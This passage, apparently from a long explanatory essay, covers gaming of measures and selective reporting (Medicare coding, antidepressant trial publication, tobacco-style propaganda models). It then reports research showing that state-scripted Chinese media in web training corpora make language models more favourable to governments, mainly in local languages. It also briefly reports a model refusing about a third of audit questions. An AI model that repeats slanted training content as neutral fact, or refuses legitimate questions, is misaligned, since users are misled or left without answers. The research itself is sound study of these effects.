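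The size of the gap is also disputed. *MedPAC* (Buck, 2026), a memo for the Better Medicare Alliance, which advocates for Medicare Advantage, cites an analysis by leaders of the agency that runs Medicare that puts the difference in coding at only 1.5 to 2 per cent. *Medicare Advantage spending 14% higher than fee for service* (Becker's, 2026) also reports that these officials published their own estimates and that the commission's methods have been criticised. If the lower figure is right, the 5.9 per cent cut is too large. The alliance has a clear interest in that conclusion, which is a reason to check the analysis but doesn't refute it. All such estimates must compare a member's score with the one she would have had in a programme she didn't join, and nobody can observe that second score.

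### Choosing a rule that people will try to game

A decision maker who knows that people will respond to her rule can allow for this when she chooses it. In *Strategic Classification*, Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015) treat the problem as a game between two players, Jury and Contestant. Jury publishes a rule for accepting or rejecting applicants. Contestant sees the rule and may change his details before applying, but doing so takes effort or money. Jury wants her decisions to be right for the applicants as they were before any changes.

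Their main example starts from evidence that children do better at school if their parents own many books. If a school selected pupils by the number of books at home, parents would soon buy books they didn't intend to read. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the school wants children from homes with more than 100 books, and that every family would pay the price of up to 60 books for a place. If the school announces a cut-off of 100, any family with more than 40 books will buy enough to qualify. If it announces 160, families that already own more than 100 will buy the rest, and the others will find it too expensive. The school then admits exactly the children it wanted, although many of the book counts are inflated. Families with between 100 and 160 books bear the cost, because they have to buy books they won't read.

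The higher cut-off works because all the families are willing to buy the same number of books. If rich families would buy up to 200 and poor families only 20, a cut-off of 160 would admit every rich child, but poor children only from homes that already had more than 140 books. No single cut-off would correct this, because the number of books a family shows would then depend on its wealth as well as on how many it owned before.

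Hardt and colleagues give an efficient method for finding a nearly optimal rule when costs have a simple structure, such as a price for each extra book. For arbitrary costs, they prove that even getting close to the best rule is NP-hard, so no fast algorithm can do it in every case unless a widely held belief in computer science is wrong. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that, under a similar assumption, no fast algorithm can always find a local optimum, which is a rule that no small change would improve.

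Hardt and colleagues also tried their method on 7,076 short posts from Apontador, a Brazilian site for reviewing places, half of which were spam. They assumed that a spammer can easily change a message's length but loses business by removing a link or a phone number. Their filter did better than a standard one once spammers gamed the filter even a little, and it kept its advantage when the assumptions about how easily spammers could make each change were partly wrong. But they calculated the spammers' responses instead of observing them, and real spammers may find changes that the model doesn't include.

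Many lenders try to prevent gaming by keeping their scoring rules secret. Hardt and colleagues consider this unreliable, because rules leak and outsiders can often work them out from the decisions.

### Why it can help to use the data less

When people differ in their ability to game, Frankel and Kartik recommend giving the score less weight than its predictive power seems to justify. In *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, the decision maker's own rule creates the stakes. If she multiplies the score by a weight w, people have more reason to inflate it when w is larger, so the score becomes

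y = x + m·w·g

In the worked example, m is 1, and x and g are independent, each with a variance of 1. An analyst who studied scores from before anyone had a reason to game them would find that each extra point meant one extra point of quality, so she would set w to 1. People would then begin to game the scores, and only half the variance in the new scores would come from quality.

If she estimated the weight again from these new scores, she would get 0.5. The lower weight would discourage gaming, so her next estimate would be 0.8, followed by 0.61, and after further rounds she would settle at 0.68. This is the fixed point, where the weight is the best one for the data that people produce in response to it, so estimating it again would not change it. Yet Frankel and Kartik prove that she would make more accurate decisions by committing to a lower weight, 0.59 in this example.

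| How she treats the score | Weight (w) | Share of variance from quality | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores it | 0 | 100% | 1.00 |
| Commits to the best weight | 0.59 | 74% | 0.29 |
| Re-estimates until the weight settles | 0.68 | 68% | 0.32 |
| Keeps the weight from before gaming began | 1 | 50% | 1.00 |

These errors assume that she also subtracts the average amount of gaming. Even then, using the original weight is no better than ignoring the scores. Re-estimating the weight removes most of the error, and committing to a lower weight removes about 9 per cent of the rest.

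The last improvement is possible because 0.68 is already the best weight for the data it produces, so lowering it slightly barely affects how well she uses those data. But the lower weight gives people less reason to game the measure, which makes the data more informative. A developer who regularly retrains a model on fresh data is roughly following the policy in the third row. That is much better than never retraining, but it doesn't account for how the model's use of the data changes the data people produce.

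She has to commit to the lower weight, which is difficult. Once people have responded to 0.59, the weight that best fits their scores is 0.74, and she will be tempted to switch to it. If they expect her to switch, they will game more from the start. Competition makes the commitment harder still, since a bank that deliberately underuses credit information will lose out to banks that don't. Frankel and Kartik suggest that college admissions might become less accurate as colleges compete more, because each will use test scores as fully as it can.

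Their results suggest giving more weight to the measures that are hardest to manipulate when several are available. A credit score might rely more on the length of a person's credit history and less on how much of her credit she is using, if the first is harder to change. Geruso gave similar advice about Medicare in the UT Austin release, arguing that payment formulas should give less weight to the conditions most open to manipulation.

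### When rewards improve the thing they measure

People respond to rewards by doing better work as well as by gaming the measure. In *Performance Pay and Productivity*, Edward Lazear (2000) studied Safelite, an American company that replaces car windscreens, as it moved from hourly wages to payment per windscreen. Output per worker rose by 44 per cent. About half of this came from the same workers doing more, and most of the rest from changes in who worked there. The number of windscreens fitted captured most of what the company wanted, and workers had little to gain from rushing because they had to redo bad work in their own time.

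Hospital waiting times in England show both real improvement and false records. Politicians had been pressing hospitals to shorten their waiting lists. *Inappropriate Adjustments to NHS Waiting Lists* (National Audit Office, 2001) found that nine hospital trusts had improperly altered theirs, affecting nearly 6,000 patient records. Statistical tests can sometimes expose such alterations, for example when too many waits end just inside a limit.

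The government then increased the pressure by lowering the limits on waiting times, publishing hospital ratings and threatening to dismiss managers who failed. In *Incentives and Targets in Hospital Care*, Carol Propper and colleagues (2010) compared England with Scotland, which had a similar health service without this regime. Waiting times fell in England relative to Scotland. The researchers found no evidence that English hospitals had neglected work that the government monitored less closely, or that patients left hospital in worse health. Because the waiting times came from hospital records, some of the fall could still reflect changes in how hospitals recorded waits, but the results are evidence against the idea that targets always do more harm than good.

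Rewards seem most likely to work when it is hard to raise the measure without doing the work, and when the measure covers most of the job or somebody checks the rest. The case for a strong reward also depends on what the decision maker wants. Frankel and Kartik note that if she values the extra output itself, she may want to give the score more weight than would be best for accurate decisions. She may also want to do this if the ability to raise a score is worth finding, since a student who can prepare well for a test may also prepare well for university courses. In Frankel and Kartik's example with m = 1, the college should give the score more weight than it has at the fixed point if this ability makes up more than about 38 per cent of what the college is looking for.

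A reward can improve performance and still make the data worse. If a bonus leads every school to teach more arithmetic, and some schools also coach pupils in guessing, children may know more while their scores become a poorer guide to which schools teach best. Comparisons with earlier years also become less reliable, because part of any rise may come from coaching. A developer who uses the scores as training data needs to know about this loss of reliability, even if the school board rightly cares more about the improvement in arithmetic.

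### Conclusions that an institution cannot write down

An institution can also reward its staff for reaching acceptable conclusions, even if no bonus depends on a number. Hoffman's *Parkinson's Law and the Ideology of Statistics* makes this argument about a World Bank development project in Lesotho, relying on a review of a book about the project. According to the review, the Bank's staff began with three facts. Most rural people grew crops but earned little from them. More than 60 per cent of the young men worked in South African mines and sent money home. Many families had large herds of underfed cattle, which they seldom sold even when short of money.

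Hoffman asked himself what he would recommend if he knew nothing else, and thought of loans for farm equipment or cattle feed, better access to markets and cheaper ways for the miners to send money home. According to the review, the project instead took a village's best plots without compensation and used them to grow wood and keep ponies. He doubts that a lack of information could explain such a choice.

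Hoffman attributes this to unwritten rules that anyone drafting a recommendation at the Bank has to follow. The recommendation must not reduce the number of people who work under the writer's boss, or cast doubt on the reasons for having the department or the Bank. It must spend money through official channels. It may ask for more research if that means another report or a formal study, but not if it means sending someone to look around and ask questions. Hoffman thinks that staff seldom feel restricted by these rules, because they gradually stop thinking of the alternatives.

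The evidence for this is thin. Hoffman infers the rules from the outcome and from what he has read about other bureaucracies, and he quotes no staff or internal drafts. He also added a note at the top of the essay saying the project may not have happened as described, so the case can illustrate his hypothesis but can't confirm it. The hypothesis is plausible, since an employee who recommends closing her own department has much to lose.

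If he is right, a report can contain accurate statistics and still have a conclusion that is almost worthless as evidence. If the staff would have recommended an official spending programme whatever they found, the recommendation has a likelihood ratio close to 1. A reader who knows the rules can ignore it and draw her own conclusions from the three facts, but she can't recover observations that the staff left out because they pointed towards an unacceptable answer. A developer who corrected every inflated figure in a collection of such reports would still lack those observations.

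## How true statements add up to a false picture

The World Bank staff in Hoffman's account could mislead their readers by leaving things out, without writing a false sentence. Selective reporting works best when honest research gives mixed results, because an interested party can then choose from real findings on both sides.

### Choosing among honest studies

Suppose a treatment succeeds for 60 per cent of patients. Many teams test it on 10 patients each and report their results honestly. A company that sells a rival treatment collects all the studies and circulates only those with 5 successes or fewer.

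If each patient has a probability p of success, the probability that a study of n patients has exactly x successes is

P(x) = [n! / (x!(n − x)!)] · p^x · (1 − p)^(n − x)

Suppose a treatment works 60 per cent of the time, and a company circulates only those ten-patient studies in which it worked for five patients or fewer. About 37 studies in every 100 will qualify, and their average success rate will be about 44 per cent. A reader who sees only these studies would conclude that the treatment fails more often than it works, although every figure in them is correct. More research wouldn't correct her mistake, because the circulated studies would still average about 44 per cent.

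Suppose she is trying to decide whether the success rate is 60 or 40 per cent. A success is 1.5 times as likely if the rate is 60 per cent, and a failure is 1.5 times as likely if it is 40. Ten circulated studies typically contain 44 successes and 56 failures. If she takes them at face value, the 12 extra failures give a likelihood ratio of 1.5^12, or about 130 to 1, in favour of 40 per cent, which is the wrong answer.

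Study size matters a great deal. The table below shows what happens if researchers divide 1,000 patients into studies of different sizes and the company circulates every study in which half the patients or fewer recovered.

| Patients per study | Studies run | Average number the company can circulate | Success rate in those studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 400 | 0% |
| 10 | 100 | 37 | 44% |
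| 100 | 10 | 0.3 | 49% |

With 100 patients per study, the company would have nothing to circulate about three times out of four.

### Antidepressant trials in the journals and in the regulator's files

Measuring selective reporting requires a list of everything a producer could have published. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has such a list for new medicines. Companies must register the trials they will use to support an application, state in advance how they will analyse them, and submit the results whatever they are.

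*Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner et al., 2008) compared the FDA's files on 12 antidepressants with the medical journals. The files covered 74 trials with 12,564 patients.

| The FDA's view of the trial | Published in agreement with the FDA | Published as positive against the FDA's view | Unpublished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive (38 trials) | 37 | 0 | 1 |
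| Negative or questionable (36 trials) | 3 | 11 | 22 |

A doctor who read all the published articles would have thought that 94 per cent of the trials had succeeded, compared with 51 per cent in the FDA's files. The drugs also looked more powerful than they were. Turner and colleagues calculated the effect size, which is the difference in average improvement between patients on the drug and patients on a placebo, divided by the standard deviation. They found that it was 0.41 in the journals and 0.31 in the files. When they combined each drug's trials, every drug still did better than a placebo, so the published results exaggerated a real benefit.

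Omitted trials explain only part of that gap. If we use the FDA's figures but count only the published trials, the effect size is 0.37. So the missing trials account for about 0.06 of the 0.10 difference, and the way the journals presented the remaining trials accounts for about 0.04. In the 11 articles that contradicted the FDA, the planned main result was not statistically significant, and the article highlighted a more favourable result as if it were the main one. Nine of these articles left out the planned result. This is selection within a trial, although presenting a different result as the main one comes close to a false statement.

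Turner and colleagues could not tell whether companies had held back their manuscripts or journals had rejected them. Robert Rosenthal, who worked on the study, had called the general difficulty the "file drawer problem" in 1979. *Prying Open the File Drawer* (Sparks, 2009) recounts his worst case, in which journals contain only the 5 per cent of studies that find an effect by chance when there is none.

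The record has since improved. Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022), in *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy*, repeated the comparison for four antidepressants that the FDA approved between 2008 and 2013. The FDA judged 15 of the 30 trials positive. Journals accurately reported all 15 of those, but only 7 of the rest (47 per cent, up from about one in ten for the older drugs). Of the other eight, six were never published, and the company behind the remaining two combined them in a single article, where it got a favourable result by changing how it handled patients who dropped out. With the method it had originally specified, the combined result would not have been significant.

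The effect size for the newer drugs was 0.29 in the journals and 0.24 in the files, so the inflation had fallen from 0.10 to 0.05. It disappeared when the researchers counted only doses that the FDA had clearly approved. This is a weaker test, because the FDA approves the doses that did well in trials, and companies have little reason to hide those results. The sample is also small, and most of the unpublished trials concerned a single drug.

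### A propagandist who falsifies nothing

The antidepressant studies show how far selection changed the published record, but not how it changed people's beliefs. *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner, 2018) studies the effect on beliefs with a simulation based on the American tobacco industry. In 1954, an industry committee sent nearly 200,000 doctors, journalists and policy makers a pamphlet that emphasised research favourable to the industry and questioned the rest.

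In the simulation, scientists compare an established treatment that works half the time with a new one that in fact works slightly more often. Scientists who think the new treatment is better test it and share their results with colleagues. Policy makers do no research and start out sceptical of the new treatment. They revise their beliefs by Bayes' rule, using results from some of the scientists and from a propagandist. The propagandist sees every study and passes on only those that make the new treatment look worse. Under many settings, the scientists all came to believe that the new treatment was better, while the policy makers became nearly certain of the opposite.

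Whether the policy maker moves towards the truth depends on how the evidence she hears directly from scientists compares with the evidence the propagandist selects. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that every scientist in a field tests the treatment on 10 patients, and she hears directly from 10 scientists. Each of their studies has on average 2 more successes than failures, so together they give her a surplus of 20 successes. The propagandist selects from the whole field, and his selection contains on average 0.47 more failures than successes for each scientist in the field. In a field of 40 scientists he supplies a surplus of about 19 failures, and she moves slowly towards the truth. In a field of 50 he supplies about 24, and she moves away from it. The extra scientists are as honest as the others, but they leave her worse informed because she hears only those of their studies that suit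 the propagandist.

Weatherall and colleagues likewise found that policy makers did better when they consulted more scientists, when each study was larger and when the new treatment had a bigger advantage. Adding scientists to the field often left policy makers worse off if they consulted no more of them than before. A long scientific debate also helped the propagandist in settings where he was winning, because it gave him more studies to choose from.

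A propagandist can also run his own studies and publish only the misleading ones. For a given budget, this worked best when the studies were as small as possible. Sharing other researchers' misleading studies was often more effective, since a large field produces them at no cost to him and readers can't dismiss them as the industry's own work.

Selection can do harm even without a propagandist. In another version, policy makers got all their information from a journalist who tried to be fair by reporting one result for each side in every round. They still moved towards the truth, but never faster than if he had picked two results at random, and often much more slowly. A corpus that gives equal space to both sides of a question can therefore understate how strongly the evidence favours one of them.

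These policy makers are more trusting than many real ones, because they give the propagandist's studies the same weight as any others. They may also count a study twice if they hear about it from both the scientist and the propagandist. Removing the double counting weakened the propagandist but gave similar results overall. Weatherall and colleagues left out the runs in which the scientists settled on the worse treatment, which were at most a tenth of the total. The simulation shows that the strategy can work. Weatherall and colleagues rely on the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway for evidence that the tobacco industry used it.

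### Readers who learn whom to trust

*The Problem of Intransigently Biased Agents* (Holman and Bruner, 2015) considers what happens when readers can stop listening to a bad source. The company in its model tests only its own drug, and its results come from a distribution that makes the drug look better than it is. This is cruder than selecting real results. Doctors prescribe whichever drug they think is better, and they learn from the company's results, their own and those of the colleagues they are connected to.

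If doctors must give every source equal weight, they never settle permanently on the better drug. Once they have all abandoned the company's drug, the only new data about it come from the company, so eventually one of them tries it again. In one set of simulations, six doctors prescribed the better drug 42 per cent of the time when most of them had few colleagues to learn from, and 63 per cent of the time when all six shared results with each other.

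Holman and Bruner then let the doctors give less weight to sources whose results were surprising given what the doctors already believed. The better drug worked 51 per cent of the time and the company's drug 50 per cent, but the company reported its own drug's rate as 8 points higher than it was. Doctors who couldn't adjust their trust almost never came to prescribe the better drug, while those who could did so 80 per cent of the time. Large exaggerations were easier to detect than small ones. But some doctors the company had already influenced kept listening to it because its results matched their beliefs.

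A selective sharer would benefit from the same weakness. Suppose a source sends a reader ten studies of the treatment in the first example, each with 5 successes or fewer. If she thinks the treatment works 60 per cent of the time, she should be suspicious, because ten unselected studies would all have results that low only about 4 times in 100,000. If she thinks it works 40 per cent of the time, she would expect this about 16 times in 100, so she has little reason to suspect anything.

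### Funding researchers who already agree

An interested party can also influence which honest studies exist. *Experimentation by Industrial Selection* (Holman and Bruner, 2017) gives the example of drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats. Most heart attacks followed an irregular heartbeat, so many doctors expected the drugs to prevent heart attacks. Some researchers tested the drugs by measuring heart rhythm, which took days or weeks. A more cautious group around Harvard measured deaths, which took years.

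Drug companies funded researchers who measured heart rhythm. These researchers published a great deal, wrote textbooks and sat on FDA advisory panels, and their method gradually became the standard. When one of them identified a potentially deadly side effect and began testing the drugs more rigorously, the companies cancelled his contracts. A large trial later showed that the drugs greatly increased the risk of death, and by one estimate they had killed tens of thousands of people or more.

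According to Holman and Bruner, the leading researchers already held their views before they took industry money. Holman and Bruner simulated 20 researchers who ignore who pays them, to show that funding can mislead a field without changing anyone's mind. The researchers' methods differ, so some overrate a drug and others underrate it. Industry pays for extra trials by those whose methods favour its drug, and newcomers tend to learn their methods from the most productive researchers. The more industry spent, the less often the group reached the right conclusion.

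In the simulation, public money made matters worse when the funding body supported the most productive researchers, because industry had helped to make them productive. Public money helped when the body ignored industry-funded work in judging applicants. None of this happens if all the researchers use the same method, since industry then has nothing to choose between. The simulation also leaves out tests of the methods themselves, such as the trial that finally counted deaths.

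A developer cannot remove this kind of bias by deleting industry-funded papers. Researchers without industry funding also used heart rhythm as their measure, so their papers would still overstate the drugs' benefits. Publishing every result would not help either, because in this case nobody ran the studies that would have supplied the missing evidence.

### When silence gives the facts away

A reader who knows that someone is holding back evidence can learn from that person's silence. Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) and Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981) develop the theory for a seller who can prove his claims.

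Suppose a product's quality is equally likely to lie anywhere from 0 to 100, and each seller has an unforgeable certificate that states it exactly. If all the sellers kept quiet, buyers would assume the average, 50. Every seller above 50 would then rather show his certificate. Once they did, buyers would value the silent sellers' products at 25, so every seller above 25 would show his too. This continues until only the worst seller has no reason to speak. Sceptical buyers therefore learn the quality of every product, even though every seller would like them to overrate his.

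The argument fails if buyers can't tell whether a seller has any evidence. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* gives the example of a quality test that is occasionally inconclusive. A seller with a bad result can then keep quiet, and buyers may think his test was inconclusive.

Suppose one seller in four has no usable result. In equilibrium, sellers who know their quality is above 33 disclose it, and those who know it is lower stay silent. Half of all sellers are then silent. Half of these have no result, and their quality averages 50. The other half are hiding results that average about 17. Buyers can't tell the two groups apart, so they value every silent seller's product at 33, which is why nobody below 33 wants to disclose. Even if only one seller in 100 had no result, sellers who knew their quality was below about 9 would still stay silent.

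A developer who trains a model on text is in a weaker position than these buyers, who can at least see which sellers are silent. A text corpus does not indicate where a study was withheld, and pretraining has no way to detect that one is missing. The FDA's list has an entry for each unpublished antidepressant trial, but a collection of journal articles does not. A model could learn that trials were missing if the collection included Turner and colleagues' article, but they could write it only because the regulator had kept its files. A gap also does not always mean that someone withheld bad news, since often nobody collected the evidence.

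### Text that somebody removes

Someone other than the writer may select which text remains available. A government may delete what its citizens write, as with state censorship of Chinese text, and a publisher may withdraw articles or block the crawlers that gather training text. This can bias the remaining text about a fact when the chance that a text disappears depends on what its writer said about that fact.

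Suppose residents near a factory post 1,000 honest accounts of its effects, of which 600 are complaints and 400 are favourable. If a censor deletes 500 of the complaints, 80 per cent of the remaining accounts are favourable. If the website instead deletes half of each kind to save space, the favourable share stays at 40 per cent, so the smaller collection is as representative as the original.

Removals for commercial reasons can still distort the picture. If newspapers that pay reporters to investigate factories block crawlers more often than the factories' own websites do, a corpus will contain too much of what the factories say, even though no newspaper meant to hide anything. Censorship can also affect what people write in the first place. If residents expect the censor to delete their complaints, some will stop posting them, and even a complete list of deletions would understate what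 is missing.

### Correcting for what is missing

The most direct correction is to make researchers register their studies publicly before they know the results. A US registry, ClinicalTrials.gov, opened in 2000, but researchers were slow to use it. In 2004, leading medical editors announced that they would publish only trials registered in advance, and registrations rose by 73 per cent within five months in 2005. A 2007 US law made registration compulsory for many trials and led to a public database of their results.

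Turner and colleagues think it reasonable to credit these rules with much of the improvement in antidepressant research, but they acknowledge that lawsuits and bad publicity might have produced it anyway. Compliance was still poor when they wrote in 2022. The US authorities had left more than $5 billion in fines uncollected, and many journals still published trials that researchers had registered late or not at all. Turner and colleagues also recommend Registered Reports, in which a journal decides whether to accept a study before anyone knows the result. More than 300 journals offered this, but few major medical journals did.

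Registration requires someone to know in advance that evidence is coming. That is practical for drug trials, but nobody registers a restaurant meal before deciding whether to review it. Without a register, an analyst can try to infer what is missing from the evidence that is available. One common method is the funnel plot, which plots each study's result against its size. If small studies appear only when their results are impressive, the plot is lopsided. *Adjustment for reporting bias in network meta-analysis of antidepressant trials* includes funnel plots for the published trials of the 12 older antidepressants. None looks lopsided, although the FDA's files show that the published record was biased. A likely reason is that the unpublished trials were about as large as the published ones, with a median of 146 patients compared with 153. Other tests include some that check for bunching in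 published p-values, but in 2008 Turner and colleagues knew of none that could reliably detect selective reporting or rule it out.

A selection model goes further than a test by specifying how likely each result is to become public, which the analyst uses to correct the estimate. In the first example, the probability that a study has 5 successes or fewer is 0.37 if the treatment works 60 per cent of the time and 0.83 if it works 40 per cent of the time. An analyst who knows the company's rule takes the probability of each circulated result under each success rate and divides it by the figure for that rate. For each study, this multiplies the likelihood ratio in favour of 60 per cent by 0.83/0.37, or about 2.3. Over ten studies, the correction is large enough to reverse the conclusion.

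| How the reader treats the ten circulated studies | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|
| Takes them at face value | 130 to 1 for a success rate of 40% |
| Knows that the company circulates studies with 5 successes or fewer | 28 to 1 for a success rate of 60% |
| Wrongly thinks the limit is 6 successes or fewer | Nearly 2 to 1 for a success rate of 40% |

Selected data can therefore give an accurate picture if the reader knows the selection rule. But in this example, getting the limit wrong by one patient leads to the wrong answer again. The reader may notice that none of the ten studies has exactly 6 successes, but even if the limit really were 6, this would happen by chance about once in 200 times at a success rate of 60 per cent, and about 3 times in 10 at 40 per cent. A developer working with web text faces many selectors at once, each with an unwritten rule.

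## How interested authors of web text shape language models

Before an article affects a chatbot's answer, its author puts it on a website, a crawler copies the page, and a company or research group cleans the copies and removes duplicates to make a corpus. Developers then pretrain a model on the corpus and adjust how it answers. Many corpora start from Common Crawl, a public archive that held text from more than 250 billion web pages by February 2024. Every month its crawler selects addresses from a long list and saves the pages. It can't get past some paywalls, and publishers can opt out of being crawled. Authors who want everyone to read their work therefore have an advantage over those who want to charge readers.

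Many chatbots also search the web when they answer a question, which gives authors a second, faster way to influence the answers. A chatbot can name a page it has just found, and the user can then ask who wrote it and why. Pretraining usually loses the source of a claim, so the user sees the claim without knowing that anyone had a stake in it.

### Scripted news in a training corpus

Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) followed this path from beginning to end for Chinese state media in *State media control influences large language models*, a Nature article consisting of six studies. For the first, they collected two sets of articles that the Chinese state had written or selected, and they call both sets state-coordinated media. One set contains about 530,000 newspaper articles from 2012 to 2022 that followed a script from the central government. The other contains about 199,000 articles from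 Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches the ideas of China's leader, Xi Jinping.

They compared these articles with the 189 million Chinese documents in CulturaX, an open corpus made from Common Crawl. Two documents counted as a match if they shared enough sequences of five words. Two research assistants checked pairs just above the threshold. One judged that 86 per cent of them involved copying, and the other judged that 95 per cent did.

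About 3.1 million documents, or 1.64 per cent, matched. Among documents that named political leaders or institutions, the share ranged from 3 to 24 per cent, depending on the name. Documents about football or the weather matched at about the overall rate. A model trained on this corpus therefore gets much more than 1.64 per cent of its material on Chinese politics from the state.

Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, an article by the same researchers, reports that state-produced news is 41 times as common in such a corpus as Chinese Wikipedia. That figure includes news passages copied anywhere on the web but counts only Wikipedia pages on Wikipedia's own site. When the researchers searched for copied text from both, using collections of similar size, state-coordinated media produced 12 times as many matches.

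Only 12 per cent of the matching documents came from a known government or news site. Most were other pages that repeated some of the official wording. A developer who blocked every government and news site would therefore keep most of the matching text.

CulturaX is public, but the companies behind the best-known chatbots don't disclose what they train on. So the second study tested whether their models had memorised official phrases. The researchers picked 1,000 phrases of 20 words that were typical of state-coordinated media, gave five commercial models the first ten words of each and checked whether they produced something close to the rest. The models did so for 3 to almost 10 per cent of the phrases, at least as often as for common phrases from the rest of the Chinese web. The models were therefore probably trained on official text, but memorising a phrase doesn't necessarily change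 what a model says about the government.

### What scripted articles do to a model

The third study tested that directly. Waight and colleagues continued pretraining Llama 2 13B, an open model that had seen very little Chinese, on up to 64,000 Chinese documents. They did this separately with scripted news, unscripted articles from state-controlled media with similar topics and dates, and ordinary web documents from CulturaX that didn't match state-coordinated media. They then trained each version in the same way, in English, to answer questions. Another model compared their answers to 144 questions about China with those of a version that had received no extra Chinese text.

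After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave the answer more favourable to the Chinese government almost 80 per cent of the time. The other two sets of documents also made its answers more favourable, but by less. The researchers cite its answers to "Is China an autocracy?" as an example.

| Documents added | The model's answer, in short |
|---|---|
| None | Yes, with power concentrated in the central government |
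| 64,000 ordinary web documents | Yes, under the leadership of the Communist Party |
| 64,000 unscripted state-controlled articles | No, the system is a hybrid |
| 64,000 scripted articles | No, China is a democracy |

Scripted praise is almost no evidence that leaders govern well, because the newspapers would print it either way. A reader who knew about the scripts would hardly change her mind after reading 6,400 such articles, but the model, which had only learned to predict them, changed its answers.

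The size of the effect in commercial models could be quite different. All the documents in the scripted set came from the state, whereas about one in 61 Chinese documents in CulturaX matches state-coordinated media. The scripted documents also came last in training, and the most recent training data tends to influence a model most. Waight and colleagues got similar results with a newer model, Llama 3.1, but they present the experiment as evidence of a plausible mechanism and don't claim it imitates commercial training.

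The extra training affected answers in Chinese the most, and it affected answers in Japanese more than those in languages whose writing is less similar to Chinese. If commercial models were trained on the same kind of text, their answers should be more favorable to the Chinese government in Chinese than in English.

### The same question in two languages

To test this prediction, Waight and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 political questions in both languages. They translated the answers so that each pair was in one language, then asked nine research assistants, who were not told the original languages, which answer was more favourable. The assistants chose the answer to the Chinese-language version 75.3 per cent of the time for questions about China and 52.8 per cent of the time, close to chance, for questions about other subjects.

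The researchers then used language models to judge answers from more systems. The answer to the question asked in Chinese was rated more favourable to China 72.6 per cent of the time for GPT-3.5 and 84.0 per cent for the larger GPT-4o. The figures were 68.8 per cent for Claude Sonnet and 88.2 per cent for the larger Claude Opus. Several models also gave more favourable answers about Russia and North Korea in Chinese, but showed no clear pattern for the United States or Britain.

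A fifth study got similar results with questions that people had asked ChatGPT or posted on Chinese question-and-answer sites. Half of the political requests to ChatGPT in the sample were for writing, such as a school essay or a work document. Some of that writing may end up on the web, where a crawler can collect it again.

The sixth study covered 37 other countries, each home to at least 70 per cent of the speakers of its official language. Waight and colleagues asked about each country's leaders and institutions in its own language and in English, and compared the results with the country's score on the World Press Freedom Index. The less free the press, the more the answers in the local language favoured those in power. In the freest countries, there was little difference between the languages, or the local answers were slightly less favourable. The researchers found no such pattern when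 they asked about the United States and China in the same languages, so these languages don't simply make a model more polite about governments in general.

### Whether newer models behave differently

The commercial models in these studies date from 2024 or earlier, so the team repeated the main tests on newer ones, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. *Model Audit*, part of the article's companion website, reports that every commercial model tested still gave more favourable answers about China's leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English. Solomon Messing, one of the researchers, writes on his blog, solomonmg, that across 38 countries, including China, local-language answers tended to be more favourable where the press was less free (a correlation of −0.89).

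Unlike the old tests, the new ones leave out questions that a model refused to answer in either language, which could affect the results. *Cross-National Audit* reports that the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro refused about a third of the questions in the international test, while GPT-5.5 refused 2.5 per cent. If models refuse the most sensitive questions, the remaining ones may not represent the full set.

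Messing also reports that newer models have memorised far more official phrases, but this comparison is less reliable. *Memorization Evidence* explains that the team instructed the new models to continue each phrase without comment and let them write up to four times as much. The team also counted a match anywhere in the reply, so longer replies had more chances to match. Larger models tend to memorise more, but these changes could account for some of the increase.

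### Other explanations for the language gap

Waight and colleagues accept that no single study proves their case, and that each result could have a more innocent explanation. Chinese authors may sincerely think better of their government than English-speaking authors do, in which case a model that reproduces their views represents opinion accurately. The Llama experiment provides some evidence for this, since ordinary Chinese web text also made the model more favourable to the government. But scripted articles had a larger effect than other articles on similar events, so the scripts seem to add to the effect of what people would have written anyway.

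If patriotism alone were the cause, Norwegian answers should also flatter Norway, but the international results don't show this for free countries. The slope could still have more than one cause. Newspapers that compete for readers often print bad news, so part of the difference may come from harsh coverage in free countries as well as flattering coverage elsewhere. Countries with little press freedom also differ in wealth and in how much text they publish, and a correlation between countries can't separate these influences.

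Sincere authors can still pass on the scripts' bias, since people who have read only approved news may believe it and repeat it in their own words. The gap also extends to factual claims. NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, tested 11 chatbots on ten provably false pro-China claims. The chatbots repeated the claims 33 per cent of the time in Mandarin and 24 per cent in English. NewsGuard attributes the difference partly to the sources available in each language, but chatbots also search the web, so the audit doesn't isolate what they learned in training.

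Developers' choices after pretraining are another possible cause. DeepSeek V4 Pro has an unusually small gap between the two languages only because it praises the Chinese system in English as well. *Cross-Model Audit* therefore compares different models' answers in the same language, and finds DeepSeek's model the most favourable to China in both. Its developer may have chosen different training text, adjusted the model's answers afterwards, or both. In the Llama experiment, all three versions received the same English training at the end, so that stage can't explain the differences between them. Nobody outside the companies can rule out later training as a cause in commercial models.

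In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) studied open models trained mostly on English, using other models to classify samples of the training documents. Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones by between 1.7 and 2.6 to 1 in the pretraining corpora, and by between 4.5 and 6.3 to 1 in the data used for later training, although a smaller share of the later data was political. Across eight policy issues, such as migration and welfare, the positions in the training data had a correlation of 0.88 with the positions the models took. Most models already took these positions before later training, which suggests that pretraining matters a great deal. However, the study covered only eight issues and the corpora closely resemble each other, so the correlation can't show which documents were responsible.

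English text shouldn't be treated as neutral either, because the people who write it have their own interests. If English-language coverage of China is too harsh, accurate Chinese answers would look favourable by comparison. Waight and colleagues found broadly the same international pattern when they replaced English with Spanish or Chinese, so the result doesn't depend on using English as the baseline. But that check covers only the pattern across countries. Finding out whether the Chinese or the English answer to a given question is nearer the truth requires comparing both with an independent measure.

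### Publishers who leave the crawl

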